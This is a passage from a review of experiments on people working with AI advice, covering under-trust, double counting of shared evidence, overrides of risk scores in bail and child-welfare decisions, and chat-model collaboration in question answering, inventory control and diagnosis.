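Kong and colleagues estimated overlap and trust from an existing experiment, ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and gave a final answer. In the 2,199 pairs of answers the researchers analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% before the advice to 82.4% after it. Workers reached 85.1% with GPT-4o, but the model alone scored 88.4%. They reached 79.5% with Llama, statistically indistinguishable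 from the model's 78.7%.

Correlation neglect could hardly have caused the shortfall with GPT-4o. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete neglect. The main loss came from under-trust. Kong and colleagues estimated that workers gave the models' evidence only 0.285 of its ideal weight. At that weight, even a weak model could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%.

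The figure of 0.285 probably makes workers look more stubborn than they were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of a model's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw one response, not that record, so they could not have known when to give the model's advice its full ideal weight.

Double counting is more likely in radiology, where the doctor and the AI examine the same image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The paper first appeared in 2023 and the AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about current systems, but the way radiologists used its predictions is still informative.

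The radiologists assessed past patients' chest X-rays using the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. Because most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test, the researchers scored each assessment against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with these experts, who could all make the same mistake.

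By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Access to the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but access to the AI's predictions did not, even though they moved their own probabilities towards those predictions. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the assessments of those who were confident.

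Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent. The researchers proved that giving good advice too little weight cannot by itself make it harmful, because moving even part of the way towards good evidence helps. The harm in some cases therefore suggests that radiologists failed to allow for the evidence they shared with the AI. On these results, it was best for either a radiologist or the AI to decide alone in most cases.

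People who know a model's strengths don't always apply that knowledge. MIT describes an experiment in which people were trained on when to trust an AI. Only half formed an accurate picture of the AI, and even they were right only 63% of the time, because they didn't always follow the rules they had learned.

### Which remedies have helped

Several of these experiments included or simulated a remedy. Their tasks and comparison groups differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the remedies.

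| Remedy | Task | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the AI's answer and confidence | Beer reviews | 89% correct, against 82% alone |
| Adding an explanation of the answer | Beer reviews | 88%, no significant change from 89% |
| Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones | Film questions with wrong advice | 5 to 7 points more correct |
| Choosing the likelier answer by formula (simulated) | ChatBench | 2.6 points more correct with GPT-4o, 1.4 fewer with Llama |

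The gain on beer reviews came from showing people the AI's answer and confidence together. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without the confidence, so they could not measure what showing uncertainty contributed. Displaying confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and it does not protect people from mistakes that an AI makes with high confidence. The press release on Kong and colleagues' work proposes displaying uncertainty more selectively. If a radiologist is likely to treat the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, the software could show its uncertainty and prompt them to seek another source. The ChatBench analysis did not test this approach.

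These studies give only weak evidence that asking people to answer before they see advice protects their own view, though in principle it should. In Bansal and colleagues' review task, the AI's answer was visible from the start, which they thought made it hard for participants to think independently. On the logic questions, the advice appeared in a separate panel, and participants more often used it to check an answer they had already reached. But the two tasks differed in other ways too, so this difference may not be due to timing. All the ChatBench workers in Kong and colleagues' analysis answered first, and they still gave the models too little weight. One version of the radiology experiment also had radiologists assess each case before seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the conditions affected the quality of diagnosis, although they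 were checking their design, not testing whether answering first helps.

Prompts to think first, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people engage with a problem before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues, whom Amin and colleagues cite, reported in 2021 that such prompts can reduce over-reliance. Designers also need to know how much good advice the prompts led people to reject.

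In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer to the film questions, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to the model, this incentive raised accuracy from about 9% to about 16%. People who could choose whether to consult the model did so less often with the incentive. But people with access were still far less accurate than people without it, and far less willing to decline. People could therefore resist some of the bad advice when they had a reason to, though the stakes were too small to establish how a doctor or lawyer would behave.

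The formula in the simulation addressed under-reliance. When a worker and the model disagreed, it chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers had done so in 70%. This brought accuracy to 87.7%, just below the model's 88.4% alone. The estimated gain is optimistic, because people asking a new question have no such record. With Llama, the workers did better than the formula, even though the formula used the model's record. The workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which apparently helped more when the model was weaker.

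People use models partly to save time, and it takes time to answer before seeing the model's advice or to stop and think about it. Bansal and colleagues describe a tension between speed, accuracy and independence. When a mistake would be serious, a hospital might reasonably require a doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and skip that step for routine scans.

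## When people override a model

A person with the final say can override a model by replacing or adjusting its output. Psychologists were studying whether this improves predictions long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' judgements and simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The rules matched or beat the experts in almost all of them. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in at most 16% of the studies. One advantage of a rule is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

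One compromise is to show experts the rule's answer and let them try to improve on it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the usual result in earlier research was that people who see the prediction may do better than they did without it, but still do worse than the prediction itself.

### Risk scores and bail

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use such a score. They built one from the records of 47,141 released defendants, about 30% of whom then missed a court date or were arrested again. The score used five facts, such as age and number of previous arrests, and was about as accurate as the tools courts use.

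In the experiment, 554 online workers each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of release. The profiles gave the same five facts, plus race and gender, and some participants also saw the score. Each estimate earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a perfect estimate earns 1. People averaged 0.756 alone and 0.786 with the score, which is augmentation, but the score alone averaged 0.807, so there was no synergy.

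Participants copied the score in 41% of their estimates and moved away from it in the rest. The ten who said they had followed it completely did best, with an average of 0.81. Only 24% of the people who saw the score beat it, and some of those were probably lucky, since each judged only 25 cases.

Another experiment used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The 225 participants judged 40 real defendants. COMPAS was correct for 65.0% of them, people alone for 54.2%, and people who saw its scores for 51.0%, which is not significantly different from working alone. The scores still influenced people's judgments. When the researchers secretly raised or lowered the scores by up to three points out of ten, participants' own ratings moved by about 57% of the difference.

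In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also from 2019, Green and Chen then tried several ways of presenting a score. 1,156 people judged defendants, and 732 judged whether borrowers would repay a loan.

| What people had | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score shown after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
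| Score, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone, with no person | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. This is better evidence for answering first than the radiology and review experiments provided, although the gain was small. Neither explaining the score nor filling it in as the default answer made a significant difference.

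Outcome feedback made people less accurate. A defendant with a 30% risk either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, and many participants began to estimate the risk as 0% or 100% after seeing their first outcome. Feedback may therefore help more with questions that have a clear answer, such as identifying a bird, than with estimates of chance.

These participants were not judges, but judges override risk scores too. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Research cited by Green and Chen found that the share judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. These figures don't show whether the judges were wrong to disagree with the tool, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant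 would have done if released.

### Why adjustments lose accuracy

Let e be the correction that a prediction needs and d the adjustment that a person makes. Over many cases,

change in average squared error = average of d² − 2 × average of (d × e)

If the adjustments are random, the second term averages to zero and the adjustments only add error. Even adjustments that are usually in the right direction can increase the error. Suppose a model's predictions are always 5 points too high or too low, and a person moves each one by 8 points, in the right direction three times out of four. The average error rises from 5 points to 5.5. If the predictions were off by 20 points, the same adjustments would cut the average error to 16. People should therefore leave most predictions alone and change only those with large errors, much as the best human partners in freestyle chess did.

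Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found something closer to the opposite. Their 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted American teenagers' percentile ranks in a maths test from nine facts about each teenager. For every five teenagers, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. One group of participants had to accept the predictions, while the other could adjust them.

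Being able to adjust the model's predictions made people choose it more often, 73% of the time compared with 66% when they had to accept its answer. But the group that could make changes had a slightly higher average error, 18.0 points compared with 17.4, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

Participants adjusted 63% of the predictions. They were slightly less likely to adjust the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, than the rest (60% against 64%). Their adjustments to the worst quarter were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points against 11.3 for the rest.

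Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as a safeguard against the model's large errors. A likely reason is that the participants had only the facts the model had used. If a teenager with an unremarkable profile came near the top, nothing in the profile would have revealed the model's mistake. To catch large errors, a monitor needs information that the model did not use.

People can also lose accuracy by counting the same evidence twice. Green and Chen found that participants were more likely to go above the risk score when a defendant had many previous arrests or convictions, which the score already included. Rewarding people for accuracy may not help much. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports a bail experiment in which paying people for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the machine's advice,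 although paying them to follow it did.

### Cases the supervisor never sees

People may not learn from experience when to override a machine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan use a mathematical model to show why. In their model, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy, but the doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are. Only a biopsy can reveal whether a recommendation was right. If the doctor doesn't perform one, their opinion of the machine stays the same, which the paper calls verification bias.

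For example, suppose one patient in ten is ill, and the doctor judges 80% of both ill and healthy patients correctly. The machine is either better than the doctor, judging 90% of each group correctly, or worse, judging 70% correctly. As long as the doctor follows the machine, they see results only for the patients it flags. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third.

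Among 1,000 patients, a machine that performs better than the doctor flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. The doctor gives more weight to the false alarms than to the correct flags, and so loses trust in the machine. The doctor also gives it no credit for the 810 healthy patients it correctly spared a biopsy.

Once their trust has fallen far enough, the doctor returns to their own judgement. They then perform some biopsies that the machine advised against, and the results show that the machine was usually right. The doctor's trust recovers, they follow the machine again, and the false alarms start to accumulate. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor's opinion never settles if cases that need action are rare enough, which with these numbers means that no more than about 33% of patients are ill. Above about 65%, the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that a worse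 machine is better.

ESMT Berlin (2023), where both researchers work, points out that people can keep overriding a machine without inherently mistrusting machines. The problem may also be fixable, since it depends on the doctor learning nothing from patients who have no biopsy. In the example, the better machine flags 18% of patients and the worse one 34%, so a doctor could tell them apart just by counting flags. A hospital could also follow up some of the patients neither the doctor nor the machine considered ill.

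### Correcting a model's intermediate steps

Some models let people correct a step in the reasoning instead of the final answer. A concept bottleneck model for skin disease first estimates whether a photograph shows features that dermatologists recognise, such as plaque or scale. It then uses those estimates to judge whether the condition is malignant. In earlier automated tests, replacing wrong estimates with the true values made such models' final answers more accurate.

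Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people correct a model's estimates of the features it used to reach its answers. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. People's corrections usually made the feature estimates more accurate, but the model's final answers mostly stayed about as accurate or became less accurate.

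The main exception was a deliberately weakened blackjack model, which chose the right move in 81% of test cases, compared with 99% for the ordinary version. People's corrections sometimes improved its suggestions, perhaps because it made more mistakes.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave weight to different features than people did. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. A correct detail helps little if the model hardly uses it, and may do harm if the model uses it in a way a clinician would not expect.

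The results probably exaggerate the harm from corrections, because the researchers classed 45 of the clinicians' 93 changes as adjustments to explore the model or express uncertainty, not as clear corrections of errors. The clinicians also made the final diagnosis themselves. Those who had changed features were right 78.6% of the time and those who had not were right 78.0% of the time, while the model alone diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. Clinicians using the model did better than the model alone, but no clinicians worked without it, so the experiment cannot show whether the combination achieved synergy.

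### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

In most of these experiments, people had little or no useful information beyond what the model had. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more than their model did. They heard each call about possible abuse or neglect, could look up the family's records, and decided whether to order an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that turned the records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some of the data, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

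De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded to the faulty ones. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff ordered investigations for almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. Staff therefore seem to have identified families who needed help.

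Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. For families with the highest risk scores, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They ordered investigations in 66% of the cases with this label, but in only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. At lower scores, they were not clearly able to recognise when the risk was overstated.

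These were real decisions by trained staff, so they are more relevant to workplaces than an online bail experiment. But the study did not test whether the tool would have chosen families better on its own, so it provides no evidence of synergy. It also doesn't prove that staff noticed the errors, because someone who reads the correct records will tend to agree with a score calculated from them, even if the screen shows a different one. Whether or not staff noticed, the family benefits from a decision that doesn't depend on the faulty score.

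De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They leave open whether people who had always worked with the tool would do as well. If not, a county could gradually lose this protection as experienced staff leave.

### Using private information well

People with private information, meaning relevant facts that a model lacks, can make good overrides but don't always do so. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had participants forecast product demand with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had private information. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their information was valuable and not closely enough when it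 wasn't.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a bakery will sell 100 cakes on each day of a weekend, and the manager expects 140 a day. The manager knows that a street festival will add 40 sales on Saturday, but has only a hunch about Sunday. Averaging the two forecasts gives 120 cakes a day, which is 20 too few on Saturday and, if the algorithm is right about Sunday, 20 too many that day. The manager would do better to add only the festival's effect to the algorithm's forecast, and bake 140 cakes on Saturday and 100 on Sunday.

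Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people made better adjustments when they knew which facts the algorithm had used. Having them base their adjustments only on their private information also helped. In the formula above, both remedies tie the adjustment, d, more closely to the correction needed, e. They are most useful when people can estimate how much their private information matters. The manager may know that festivals usually add about 40 sales, but a judge who learns that a defendant has a new job may not know how much that reduces the risk.

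### Reasons other than accuracy

Bail experiments measure the accuracy of predictions, but a judge has to decide whether to release someone. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of risk would not determine how much risk justifies holding a person who has not been convicted. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about the hotline, where risk is one consideration alongside the county's resources and any recent investigation of the family. A judge may therefore have good reason to release someone whom the tool rates as high risk, so it would be a mistake to count every such override as an error.

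The right to override can also make decisions less fair. In the first bail experiment by Green and Chen, participants predicted a higher risk than the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. They seem to have reacted mainly to facts such as previous convictions, which were more common among the black defendants, and not directly to race. The child-welfare study found no sign that overrides widened the gap between black and white families. An institution that keeps people in charge for the sake of fairness therefore has to check whom the overrides affect.

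Courts and legislators often assume that the person in charge can recognise a model's mistakes. Green and Chen recount that in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a written notice about the limitations of COMPAS to accompany its scores, and told courts to use their discretion. In the first COMPAS experiment, one group saw a warning modelled on the court's language. People in that group were right about 53.5% of defendants, which was not significantly different from the 51.0% among people who saw the scores without the warning.

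The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but people may oversee a system and rarely disagree with it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that people who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether they review the predictions carefully or approve them routinely. To find out, the authorities would need to know whether the rare disagreements occur when the tool is wrong.

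In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw on Ben Green's argument that requirements for human oversight can let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. They add that some rights under the EU's data protection law, including a right to an explanation, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A reviewer who approves whatever the system produces can therefore leave the person concerned worse off, because that person gets no real second judgement and has fewer rights to challenge the decision.

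## Answering questions and making decisions with a chat model

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave a fixed piece of advice, such as a score or a label, and people could only accept, reject or adjust it. With a chat model, someone who doubts the answer can ask for the reasoning, challenge a step, add a fact the model lacked, or build the solution piece by piece. This could reduce several of the errors that one-way advice produces. For example, a doctor who asks what a diagnosis is based on can find out whether the model is relying on the same shadow on the X-ray as the doctor is.

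Conversation also creates a new source of error because the person has to describe the case, whereas software that gives one-way advice usually receives the whole case. A poor description can lead to a poor answer from a model that could have solved the problem.

### The questions people ask

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters. Kong and colleagues estimated overlap and trust from this experiment. Its 396 questions came from MMLU, a standard test of language models. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, earning ten cents for every right answer. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting because they reasoned that people usually have their own questions in their heads, not on a screen.

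In one question, the person must pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If they ask the model only which numbers round to 500, it may correctly reply that they run from 450 to 549, but the person still has to notice that 559 is outside that range. If they type in the whole question but forget the "not", the model may recommend a wrong option.

Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations resembled a normal test of the model, in which the person restated the question almost exactly, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. They also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts when given the full question. The model gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%, so most of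 these people never received the right answer. In 69% of these conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question.

People chatting with GPT-4o also sometimes reached the right answer to questions that the model almost always got wrong by itself. In 49% of those conversations, the model had supplied the right answer, and phrasing the question differently had apparently helped. Participants who had to answer each question alone before consulting the model corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

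### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data to find out who gains from a chat model and why. Their sample contains 11,008 answers from 667 people. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over working alone, and Llama by 16. They call this improvement synergy, but by the usual definitions it is augmentation.

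Average scores mix up the difficulty of the questions, people's own ability and their skill at using the model. To separate these, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different questions. It works with log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%:

log-odds alone = θ − β

log-odds with AI = κ − (β + γ)

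Here θ is a person's ability alone, and κ is their ability with the AI. The question's difficulty for people alone is β, and γ is the change in difficulty when the AI is available. For example, a person with a θ of 0 who faces a question with a β of 1 alone has log-odds of 0 − 1 = −1 of answering correctly, a 27% chance. If their κ is 1.5 and the AI lowers the question's difficulty from 1 to 0.5, their log-odds with it are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, a 73% chance.

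Three solo questions are too few to estimate one person's ability reliably, so the method pulls each estimate towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore draw conclusions only about the group as a whole. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers it had not been fitted to better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so many people who did well alone were not among the best with AI. The correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability better. The two abilities are therefore probably distinct but more strongly correlated than 0.34.

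The AI helped most on the hardest questions, and it helped people who were weaker on their own more than stronger people, partly because stronger people had less room to improve. A given difference in solo ability affected performance less than half as much with the AI as without it. Skill at working with the AI helped more on questions the model was good at. This skill therefore seems to consist at least partly of getting right answers out of a model capable of giving them, which fits what Chang and colleagues saw in the conversations. It can't consist mainly of catching the model's errors.

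### Practice, tiredness and dropping out

Everyone answered alone first and with the AI afterwards, so practice could have produced some of the gain. Riedl and Weidmann tested this on the participants who answered a second round alone before consulting the model. They did slightly worse in the second round, which suggests tiredness rather than practice. If so, the estimates slightly understate the benefit of the AI.

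Differences between the questions are not a likely explanation either, because Chang and colleagues assigned them to the two phases at random. They also assigned people to the two models at random, so the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama is fair. Too few people can have quit after starting to use the AI for the loss of dissatisfied users to explain gains of 16 and 24 points. Across the main study and its pilots, 823 people had at least one conversation with a model, and the researchers had recruited 810 to complete the task.

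The finding that weaker people gain most is less certain. Someone who is unlucky on three solo questions looks weak and will tend to score higher afterwards, with or without AI. The statistical model adjusts for this, but three questions provide little data for the adjustment.

### Whether the pairs beat the model

The design supports the claim that the models caused people to do better. Whether the pairs also beat the models depends on how one tests a model alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o scored 71% alone and Llama 39%. These figures match a test in which the model had to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely, as they do in a conversation, and both did much better. Weighting their results by the number of questions in each subject gives these averages:

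| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58% | 61% |
| Model alone, one letter only | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, answering freely | 87% | 64% |
| Person with model | 78% | 69% to 73% |

People working with GPT-4o scored 7 points higher than the model did when restricted to single-letter answers, but 9 points lower than it did when answering freely. The second comparison is fairer because people rarely restrict a chat model to one-letter answers, and by that standard there was no synergy with GPT-4o.

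People working with Llama showed some complementarity, because the pairs beat both the person and the model alone. Much of it came from the mix of subjects. Llama was better than people at mathematics and physics, while people were much better at moral reasoning, scoring 79% to Llama's 49%. Giving each subject to whichever did better alone would have scored about 70%, roughly the same as the pairs. On the moral questions, people scored 72% to 74% with Llama, below their 79% alone, although that difference was not statistically significant.

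The same problem affects the result that Riedl and Weidmann stress most, that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve. On these questions, access to the AI raised a person's chance of being right from 50% to about 69%, compared with 80% on questions the AI could solve. But Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as one the AI could not solve if the model was right in no more than half of its single-letter attempts. GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school mathematics when it had to answer with a single letter and 85% when it could answer freely, so a person could have got the right answer to many of these questions just by asking the model. In a pilot study, Chang and colleagues found 66 cases in which someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one after using a chat model, and in 63 of them the new answer matched the model's.

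Riedl and Weidmann provide better evidence in a further analysis of the free answers, limited to combinations of person and question where both partners would probably be wrong alone. In these cases, the pairs did 4.6 percentage points better than the more accurate partner (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). People whose skill with the AI was one standard deviation above average beat the oracle by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5), which requires the "collaborative" potential that Hemmer and colleagues describe. The estimates are imprecise and apply only to questions that were hard for both partners, but they are the best sign in these data that conversation can produce correct answers neither partner would have given alone.

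### The contrast with one-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann checked that their method does not find joint gains everywhere by applying it to the review and logic experiments of Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer but could not reply. When the AI was right, people with advice did 6 to 25 points better than people alone, depending on the task. When it was wrong, they did 11 to 14 points worse, and they did worse on all 23 of those items. Overall, people with advice achieved 21% to 38% of the gain that an oracle would have made over the better partner.

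People also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers often can look skilled when the AI is usually right, so a good score with one system may not carry over to one that is often wrong. The logic result may not extend to other questions either. The pairs beat either partner working alone on the experiment's 20 questions, but the advantage was no longer clearly above zero once Riedl and Weidmann treated those questions as a sample from a larger pool.

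Chang and colleagues conclude that conversation protects people in a way that static advice does not, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Participants in the older experiments saw a wrong answer, whereas the model in the newer one had failed a test requiring a single-letter answer and may well have given the right answer in conversation. A like-for-like comparison would measure how often people got the question right in conversations where the model gave a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues report that some people did, more often with Llama, but that does not establish that they did better than they would have done alone.

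### Taking the model's perspective

In human teams, the people who contribute most tend to be good at working out what others know and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Riedl and Weidmann had another language model, GPT-4.1, rate people's messages to the AI from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability. Messages scored highly if the writer explained how much they already knew, noticed what the AI still needed to be told, or asked it to check an approach. A message that told the AI to "answer this question" without including the question scored low.

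People rated higher for perspective-taking did better with the AI. The link between these ratings and how well people did alone was weaker and not clearly different from zero. The ratings also varied from question to question, and the model's responses tended to be better when a person showed more perspective-taking than usual. A fixed trait, such as experience with chat models, cannot explain why the same person gets better responses on some questions than on others. Solo ability did not predict the quality of the responses.

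The evidence that perspective-taking causes the improvement is still thin. The interval for the extra benefit in the AI condition only just excluded zero, and under some statistical assumptions it included zero. The perspective-taking rating also overlaps with what it is supposed to explain, because a message that leaves out the question will get a poor response whatever its writer believes about the model. GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the quality of the responses, though using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the messages gave similar results. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they cannot establish a causal effect. An experiment could test for one by teaching a randomly chosen group to consider what the model needs to know.

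### Ordering stock

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which each decision affects the next, unlike a series of multiple-choice questions. Someone managing a shop's stock loses sales by ordering too little and pays for storage by ordering too much, and some deliveries arrive late or never. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game based on real sales of three fashion products. The score was their profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, so a score of 1 was practically impossible.

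Everyone had help from a standard inventory formula, which sets orders from average past sales. It assumes that demand is steady and deliveries arrive as promised. The language model could also use the product description and the calendar. It followed a procedure the researchers had benchmarked on 1,320 simulated problems, mainly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Who placed the orders | Help available | Score |
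|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula | 0.482 |
| Language model | Formula, and a person's written guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula, and the language model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |

For each of three products, Baek and colleagues used as the baseline whichever did better on average, the person with the formula or the model with the formula. These baselines averaged 0.484, and the pairs beat that by 0.050, or about 10%. Because both options included the formula's advice, the experiment shows synergy between a person and a language model that already share a third source of help. That is a realistic comparison for a company that already uses such a formula, and the outcome was better than the average in the meta-analysis.

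People working with an AI can have a higher average score than either people alone or the AI alone, even if no individual beats the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the players would score 0.4 alone and half 0.6, while the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but the weaker players only match the AI and the stronger ones score what they would have scored alone.

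Baek and colleagues found a way to rule this out without having anyone play the same game twice. They compared the spread of scores among human-AI pairs with the spread they would expect if every pair only matched the better of the player's solo score and the AI's. For example, if 80% of players would score at most 0.5 on that basis, but only 30% of the pairs do, then at least 50% of players must have gained from working with the AI. By this method, at least 60% of players gained on one product, 30% on another and 36% on the third. Some players also did worse, and the average gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

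Players improved on the model's advice. When orders for one product went missing, the formula kept counting them as stock on the way, and the model did not always correct for this. Players noticed the problem and ordered more. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could make these adjustments itself, and often did. The researchers think people and the model reasoned in much the same way but did not always make mistakes at the same time.

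The score depended on who placed the orders. When the model placed them and people could only send guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than the model scored alone. The experiment covered only three products, and participants finished 187 of a possible 207 games.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Experts did less well with a chat model in one prominent trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases adapted from real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Other physicians marked the answers without knowing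 who had used the model.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial therefore found neither synergy nor clear augmentation.

The figure for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through the same six cases. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model and included the full text of each case, while the doctors wrote their own messages without training. About a third of the doctors had used ChatGPT at most once before. The marking scheme may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for listing evidence, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly. Physicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. Goh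 and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself.

They suggest that poor prompting held the doctors back. The doctors may also have stuck with their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Different explanations would call for different remedies. A doctor who leaves out much of the case needs a better way to give it to the model, while one who reads the right diagnosis and rejects it needs a reason to reconsider.

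The inventory game makes the first explanation more plausible, because its software gave the model the full state of the shop in every round and showed the player the advice, so the player did not need to know how to ask. A later randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a similar remedy in medicine. It used a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to work through a diagnosis with the clinician, so that the collaboration would depend less on the clinician's skill at prompting.

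Doctors did benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on another kind of task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases with no single right answer. Those who could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus scored higher than those with conventional resources only. This is augmentation, and it required no special software or training. A model may help doctors more in thinking of everything a good plan should include than in giving up one diagnosis for another, but this is only a guess, because the two trials used different cases and marking schemes.

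### What a stronger model could change

All of these models are well behind today's best. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model. The elementary mathematics results in ChatBench suggest what happens when a model is nearly perfect. GPT-4o alone got 99% of the questions right, people alone about 80%, and people with GPT-4o 90% to 92%. The model helped people a great deal, but synergy was practically impossible because GPT-4o alone got only 1% of the answers wrong. Current models would probably leave almost as little room for synergy in ChatBench's harder subjects.

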